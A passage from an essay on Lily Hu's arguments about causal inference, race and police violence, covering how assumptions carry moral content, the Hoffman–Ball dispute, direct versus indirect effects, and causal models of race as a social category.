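The factual claim is that statistical assumptions have empirical content. Hu contrasts two kinds of assumption in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, a post for the Law and Political Economy Project. One is a technical convenience, such as the assumption that random errors follow a bell curve. The other is a claim about how policing works, such as the assumption that race is unrelated to whether a stop turns violent once researchers have accounted for everything in the police records. Hu thinks this assumption about race is very probably false.

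Few statisticians would deny that such assumptions are claims about the world, but rejecting a study because of its conclusion risks motivated reasoning. Every observational study has a doubtful assumption somewhere, so readers can always find one in a study they dislike and not scrutinise other studies in the same way. Hu answers that the same empirical standards must apply to the whole of any method. That is a good rule, but Hu applies it unevenly. She criticises Gaebler and colleagues for relying on intuition and says they offered no further support, although they had run a sensitivity analysis and talked to local attorneys. She does not examine the assumptions that Knox and colleagues needed for their own estimates.

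Hu also claims that the assumptions have moral content. She argues this only briefly in the Boston Review essay, saying that a researcher who makes assumptions about society brings in an "initial dose of normativity". But whether officers ignore white jaywalkers is a factual question, however much the answer matters morally. The Law and Political Economy post gives a better example, in which two experts in a discrimination case disagree about whether to compare only people with the same record of parole violations. One thinks this makes the comparison fair, and the other replies that race may have influenced the parole record. Researchers can publish both comparisons and explain what each one measures, but a court must still make a moral judgment about which differences between people justify treating them differently.

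Values can also affect how much evidence a person demands. Hu says that researchers' choices show what they are "willing to be wrong about", and wrongly clearing the police harms different people than wrongly accusing them does. But a moral conviction is not evidence about what officers do, so caring more about racial justice gives the first reader in the calculation above no reason to change either the 90 percent or the 0.05.

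People with the opposite convictions can reason the same way. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the police are unbiased and reads a study that finds bias. With the probabilities reversed, this person ends up 77 percent sure that the police are unbiased and distrusts the method as much as the first reader. Hu accepts that sincere attempts to be rational can lead people to opposite conclusions. Hu replies that everyone starts from somewhere, and that inquiry with open political commitments need not be less truthful than "self-styled neutral deference to the status quo". This is a fair defence against the charge that only activists have starting points, but it gives neither side a reason to think its starting point is correct.

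Hu's most ambitious claim concerns the experience of protest movements. The essay describes activists who see police and prisons as "instruments of racial terror" and expect any good statistical method to find that race is a significant cause of what those institutions do. Hu says that for these activists, this finding is the first test of whether a method fits the data. In the Law and Political Economy post, Hu goes further and calls the information and reasoning that marginalised people contribute through social movements "a superior form of empirical evidence". Hu states this as a belief and does not defend it there.

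People stopped by the police know things that the records omit. They can say, for instance, that they made none of the "furtive movements" an officer wrote down. It is harder for them to know how the same officer would have treated a white person, or how often such stops happen across a city. Researchers can use what these people know without ranking it above all other evidence, as Fryer did when he analysed a survey of civilians alongside police records.

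Trusting a method only if it finds an effect of race creates a further problem. Finding an effect then adds no evidence, and failing to find one can never count against the belief that race matters. Activists who apply this test are like the reader who starts at 100 percent. Hu recognises the risk, and says that indiscriminate refusal to change one's mind would make a commitment to evidence a sham. The post adds that both the "starting sketch" of society and the finished picture must face empirical scrutiny. But neither piece says what would persuade a committed reader that race does not affect police shootings. One answer might be repeated null results, from many cities, in studies that counted everyone the officers saw.

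A reader can also accept a finding but object to how people use it. Robinson, in *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?* (2020), took this approach to a study by the political scientist Omar Wasow, which found that violent protests probably tipped the 1968 presidential election to Richard Nixon. Robinson did not dispute the result, but thought it misleading to focus on the rioters' choices when the outcome had many other causes. Fryer's suggestion that Black Lives Matter should look for solutions within its own communities is open to a similar objection. Even a flawless finding of no racial difference in shootings would not support it, since he had found large racial differences in lower-level force.

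### Hoffman and Ball

In *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?*, an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Hu (2025) describes a case in which people's existing beliefs badly misled them. Drawing on the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad, Hu recounts an argument that began in 1894. R. M. Cunningham, a prison doctor, had found higher death rates among Black prisoners and concluded that Black people were inherently less healthy. M. V. Ball, a doctor at a Philadelphia penitentiary, replied that poverty and living conditions could explain the difference, and that researchers should compare people "of the same class". The statistician Frederick Hoffman defended Cunningham with new data and appeals to other experts, and insisted that the differences were "physical and permanent". In 1896 the American Economic Association published Hoffman's 329-page book, and his view prevailed.

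Hu thinks Ball was right both morally and scientifically, but rejects the comforting explanation that he was simply the better scientist. Hoffman's readers already believed that the races differed physically, and did not believe that Black and white Americans lived in systematically different conditions. Given those beliefs, Hoffman's inference was rational. Ball's request for more data looked to them like a dogmatist's refusal to face facts, much as similar requests from climate change deniers look today. Hu grants that the circularity "cuts both ways", because each man's assumptions already contained an answer to the question they were arguing about.

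This is a significant concession, because rejecting a study for its conclusion, which Hu defended in 2021, is also what let Hoffman's readers dismiss Ball. The case is awkward for Hu's use of disparities too, because neither raw nor adjusted figures reliably favour racial equality. Hoffman relied on raw differences between the races, while Ball wanted to adjust for social conditions. In the argument over police shootings, critics of the police cite the raw differences and Fryer adjusts them.

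If scientists treat racial equality as a question that must always stay open, the public may conclude that the case for it is weak, and Hu does not think neutrality justifies that risk. Eugenicists gave their audience a complete picture of society along with their numbers. Hu's remedy is political: social scientists who favour equality should offer a rival picture, including why the disparities exist and what should follow.

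Such a picture might help true findings win acceptance, but eugenics was persuasive too, so persuasiveness doesn't show that a picture is true. Hu needs another standard to judge that Ball was scientifically right, and Ball had suggested one. Hoffman assumed that social conditions could not explain the death rates, and researchers could test this by comparing Black and white people who lived in similar conditions. Hu objects that checking one assumption always requires others, which also need checking. In practice, researchers can stop when they reach something both sides accept, such as the phone data on speed in the study of Florida drivers.

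## What would it mean for race to cause police violence?

Two researchers who accept the same police records can still disagree about how much of a disparity is due to race, because they may mean different things by an effect of race. Hu raises the question of what such an effect is in the Boston Review essay but answers it elsewhere, most directly in *Direct Effects* (2020), which the online magazine Phenomenal World published eight months before the essay.

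### The nervous pedestrian

Hu begins *Direct Effects* with a 2018 report on policing from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The report found abundant evidence of racial disparities but often little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". It gives the example of an officer who stops a Black pedestrian but not a white one. According to the report, this alone does not reveal bias, because the Black pedestrian might have acted nervously while the white one stayed calm, or the officer might have met one in an alley at night and the other in a park at noon. An observer could then conclude that the officer was responding only to the situation.

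That conclusion treats nervousness as separate from race. But if Black pedestrians are more nervous around officers because officers stop them more often, their nervousness results from racial differences in policing. In such cases, researchers usually separate the direct effect of race from its indirect effects, which pass through an intermediate factor such as nervousness. Many then use the direct effect as their measure of discrimination. Hu argues that this measure is ambiguous because its size depends on which intermediate factors the researcher chooses to include.

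### Two diagrams of the same facts

In a causal diagram, each factor is a point, called a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Hu describes two diagrams of race and wages, labelled Simple and Complex. Simple has one arrow, from race to wages. Complex has that arrow and a second route, in which race affects a worker's position in a racially segmented labour market and that position affects wages.

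The two people who draw these diagrams agree on all the facts, including that race affects wages partly by steering workers into different parts of the labour market. Simple leaves out the segmented market as a background condition, much as a diagram can have an arrow from a match to a fire without a node for oxygen. The direct effect of race in Simple therefore includes the effect of segmentation, which the direct effect in Complex excludes. Anyone who equates discrimination with the direct effect will find less of it in Complex.

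The same thing happens in policing if the disputed factor is neighbourhood. Suppose police in a segregated city patrol one district heavily, with these results:

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stops in the heavily patrolled district | 80% | 20% |
| Force per 100 stops in that district | 5 | 4 |
| Force per 100 stops elsewhere | 2 | 1 |
| Force per 100 stops overall | 4.4 | 1.6 |

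Suppose also that segregation is the only reason the two groups' stops happen in different places, and that no hidden factor distorts the figures. The total effect of race on force is then 4.4 − 1.6 = 2.8 percentage points. If a diagram leaves out neighbourhood, all 2.8 points are direct. If it includes a node for neighbourhood, only the 1-point gap within each district is direct, and the other 1.8 points are indirect. A third researcher might add a node for suspicious behaviour, which officers may report more often when the person is Black, and the direct effect could then fall to zero.

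Hu thinks that anyone who adds a node makes a claim about race. A separate node for suspicious behaviour implies that officers perceive suspicion independently of race. In the Law and Political Economy post, Hu questions whether an officer's reported "sense of threat" is the non-racial assessment of risk that researchers take it to be. A node for neighbourhood implies that deciding to patrol a Black district heavily is not a decision about race.

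A statistician could reply that the figures of 2.8 and 1 do not conflict. The total effect is 2.8 points in both diagrams, and the 1 point is a precisely defined quantity, the effect that does not pass through neighbourhood. Hu grants that practitioners already know that adding factors can shrink the direct effect. The problem arises when a researcher reports 1 point as *the* direct effect and calls it the amount of discrimination. Whether the other 1.8 points are also discrimination depends on whether the city wrongs its Black residents by policing their district this way, which is a moral question.

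Diagrams at least make such choices explicit, and Hu uses them for that reason. Weinberger (2023) defends them on similar grounds in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*. He argues that benchmark tests, like Fryer's comparisons of stops with population and arrest figures, provide no evidence about discrimination without further assumptions, which causal models can represent.

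Hu also disagrees with many modellers about what race is. Hu regards it as a socially constituted category, meaning that social arrangements make people Black or white rather than merely affecting people who already are. On this view, a higher risk of segregation and poverty is part of what it is to be Black in the United States. The link is statistical, so a rich Black family in a white suburb is still Black. But if the higher risk is part of race, drawing an arrow from race to neighbourhood in a causal diagram wrongly treats part of the category as one of its effects. This objection applies to the total effect of race as well as the direct effect.

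### Jamal and Greg

Audit studies seem to avoid the choice of nodes, because researchers send matched applications that differ only in a signal of race. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names drew about 50 percent more callbacks. Hu accepts such results as evidence of discrimination, but denies that the experiment works by isolating a direct effect of race.

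Some researchers identify the direct effect with one mechanism, racial animus. But on its own, a gap in callbacks between Greg and Jamal would show only that employers dislike people named Jamal. If Katies got more callbacks than Claires, nobody would infer animus against Claires, because Claires are not a social group. In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), Hu adds that if names were mere surface traits, the employers' only fault would be irrationality. That would not explain why researchers test Greg against Jamal and not Katie against Claire. Readers recognise racism in the result because they already know a lot about race in America. Bertrand and Mullainathan used many names, so dislike of a single name is an unlikely explanation, but readers still need background knowledge to see what the names have in common.

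Other researchers define the direct effect of race as the gap that remains once everything else is equal. In practice, they match the job applicants Jamal and Greg on their résumés and ignore traits such as favourite colour. A difference in favourite colour would not matter, because it would not justify treating the applicants differently. Hu concludes that the design reflects a moral view that people with the same résumé deserve the same response from an employer.

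This is a persuasive account of why the experiment matters, but it does not make the measurement a moral judgement. The researchers' moral views affect which applicants they match and whether they call the gap discrimination. Even so, people with opposite theories of race can send out the same résumés and count the same callbacks.

A similar dispute arises over tests of whether algorithms discriminate. One method removes the effects of race that operate through causal pathways the modeller considers unfair. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu asks which white student such a test should compare with Jamal, who has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. The white student could have the same average at the same school, a 3.9 to allow for the racial gap in grades within that school, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. Each adjustment has some basis in data, so causal facts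 alone cannot determine which comparison is fair.

### If wealth were equal

At the end of *Direct Effects*, Hu discusses claims that some percentage of the racial disparity in police killings would remain if Black people had the same incomes as white people. Such claims depend on modularity, the assumption that one causal link stays the same when another changes. A modeller has to assume that race would still affect police violence just as it does now even if race were no longer linked to income.

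In the invented city, the model predicts that the gap would fall from 2.8 points to 1 if Black people's stops were spread across the districts as white people's are. That prediction assumes that officers would keep using force at the same rates in each district. But the city may patrol one district heavily because most of its residents are Black, and officers may have formed their view of Black people while working there. Desegregation could change both the patrols and the officers' views. Hu asks why anyone should expect race to cause police killings in the same way in a world with equal wealth, or expect Blackness to be the same thing there.

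This objection is strong against forecasts about a transformed society but much weaker against predictions about small changes. If one Black family moves to another district, police habits will hardly change, so the table gives a reasonable estimate of how the family's risk in a stop would differ. A reader can also take the figure of 1 point as a description of the gap within each district today, without imagining a different society.

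### What a prosecutor perceives

Many researchers study how a decision-maker responds to perceived race, which avoids the idea of changing anyone's race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what such a perception contains. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, had argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that researchers who fit race into the usual causal model have to reduce it to its outward signs.

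Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches. People there recognise witches by their warts and pointy hats, but officially a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck. An anthropologist shows observers a woman moving her mouth and waving a small stick, and records whether they scream. Sometimes the woman has the hat and warts, and sometimes she doesn't. Observers see a witch casting a spell when she has them and an ordinary woman talking to herself when she doesn't. If they learned only her weight from the hat, they would see the same act both times.

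Perceived race can also change how people interpret what they see. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research in which people more readily saw a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and other studies in which typically Black names prompted beliefs about class and criminal records. A prosecutor who learns an arrestee's race may therefore read the rest of the file differently. Suppose a researcher writes two files that differ only in the arrestee's race, Black or white, and both give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect to find the Black arrestee there and be surprised by the white one. A record with no prior arrests can also mean more when the prosecutor thinks the person belongs to a group that police arrest more often.

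Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this argument to question what Gaebler and colleagues concluded from finding that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates. Equal charging rates for people with similar case files show equal treatment only if the files are similar in the ways that ought to matter. Suppose a study compared arrestees with the same number of prior arrests and found that prosecutors charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees. Someone who thinks prosecutors may fairly discount arrests that result from discriminatory policing would not call this discrimination against white people.

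Under this argument, a researcher can still randomly vary race in a file and record how charging decisions change, including any change that comes from a prosecutor's surprise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such tests, and they say that researchers can study empirically which beliefs a perception of race triggers. They object to calling a measured difference discrimination without saying when people deserve equal treatment.

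### Does causation depend on morality?

In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, an article for the *Journal of Philosophy*, Hu starts from a puzzle about how audit studies work and argues that causal relations involving race and sex depend partly on moral and political facts. Most philosophers would grant only the weaker claim that values guide which causes people choose to investigate.

*Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) is about the common view that an act is sex discrimination if sex caused the bad treatment in the right way. Hu argues that attempts to determine whether sex was the cause end up assuming the answer. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) illustrates the difficulty. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and reasoned that an employer who fired only the man did so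 partly because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that these two people also differ in sexual orientation. A judge must already have a view about what counts as part of sex to decide which comparison isolates it.

*Making models up* (2025) addresses the general version of this problem. Philosophers have used causal models to say what caused a particular event, but nearly all their theories give different answers for different models of the same case, so they have looked for a theory of which models are apt. Simple and Complex pose the same problem for race.

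Hu's claim that morality affects causation itself is harder to accept than the claim that it affects which comparison to make. In the invented city, officers use force in 5 percent of stops of Black people in the heavily patrolled district, and that figure would be the same whatever justice required. Hu can reply that the dispute is about whether to call the gap an effect of race, and that the figures don't settle this. But people could settle it by stating exactly which comparison they mean, without concluding that moral facts change what causes what.

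In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu again argues that social inequalities define race, yet a causal test seems to require people who are equal in other respects. Hu says the talk aims to resolve this tension without giving up the scientific study of race as a cause.

### Can a causal model represent a social category?

Knox and colleagues define the effect of race by replacing the civilian in an encounter with one of another race, rather than by changing the same person's race. They hold fixed the objective circumstances, such as the place, the time and any criminal activity. This gives the question a clear meaning and can accommodate Hu's account of perception. If an officer finds a movement threatening only when a Black man makes it, the difference counts as part of the effect of race, because the movement is the same. Researchers would lose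 that part only if they adjusted for the officer's report of "furtive movements" as though it were an objective circumstance. But because the place stays fixed, the definition leaves out whatever race contributes through segregation. In the invented city, it counts 1 point of the effect and omits the 1.8 points that come through segregation.

Weinberger (2021) makes a similar argument about experiments in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*. He argues that many experiments alter a signal through which race influences a decision, such as a name, without needing to alter race itself. He agrees with Hu that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and normative questions, but thinks causal tests can still detect discrimination once researchers have answered those questions.

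Malinsky and Bright (2022), in *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, defend the more ambitious idea of changing race itself. They argue that, on many social constructionist views, we can sensibly ask what would have happened if a person's race had been different, without relying on discredited biology. They also think that estimates of race's effects can start an inquiry into the mechanisms of racism, which policies can then target. A reformer could use the two figures from the invented city in this way, examining segregation and patrols to understand the 1.8 points, and how officers treat people within each district to understand the remaining point. But the reformer could not learn from either figure which mechanism is unjust, so Hu's moral question would remain.

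Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give a more formal reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. If neighbourhood is part of race, a modeller cannot change race while holding neighbourhood fixed, so an ordinary diagram that treats them as separate causes is misleading. Mossé and colleagues instead model race as a high-level variable made up of lower-level features, much as the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules. The modeller must state which features make up race. Changing race then means changing those features together, and modularity has to hold only between race as a whole and the factors outside it.

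For the invented city, one modeller might count only ancestry and appearance as part of race, treat neighbourhood as separate, and get a direct effect of 1 point. Another might include neighbourhood in race and get 2.8 points. The method therefore allows causal models to represent a socially constituted category, despite the charge that they cannot. It does not determine which features belong to race, and Mossé and colleagues leave that choice open to empirical and moral challenge, much as Hu would want.

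In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) rejects an assumption he finds on both sides, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. He defines a range of effects. The all-else-equal effect, at one end, compares a decision-maker's responses to Black and white people with the same other traits. The within-race effect, at the other, compares responses when each group has its own typical mix of traits. In the invented city, the first effect is 1 point and the second is 2.8. A researcher can also hold some traits fixed and let others vary with race, for example by fixing whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, which might justify force, but not dress or neighbourhood.

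Leavitt disagrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. He argues that a white arrestee in Brownsville may be unexpected but is still white, because actual or presumed descent determines who counts as white. On this view, it makes sense to compare people of different races in similar neighbourhoods, even if the comparison leaves out much of what race means socially. A study's conclusion can depend on whether it estimates the within-race effect or the all-else-equal effect. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on campaigning in Spanish, he found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates using the within-race effect but not the all-else-equal effect.

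The within-race effect can be positive even when decision-makers ignore race. In the earlier example of night and day stops, it accounts for the whole one-point disparity. Someone who wants to know how the timing of patrols affects Black residents has good reason to use that figure. A court deciding whether an officer treated two people differently because of race would need the all-else-equal effect, which is zero in this example.
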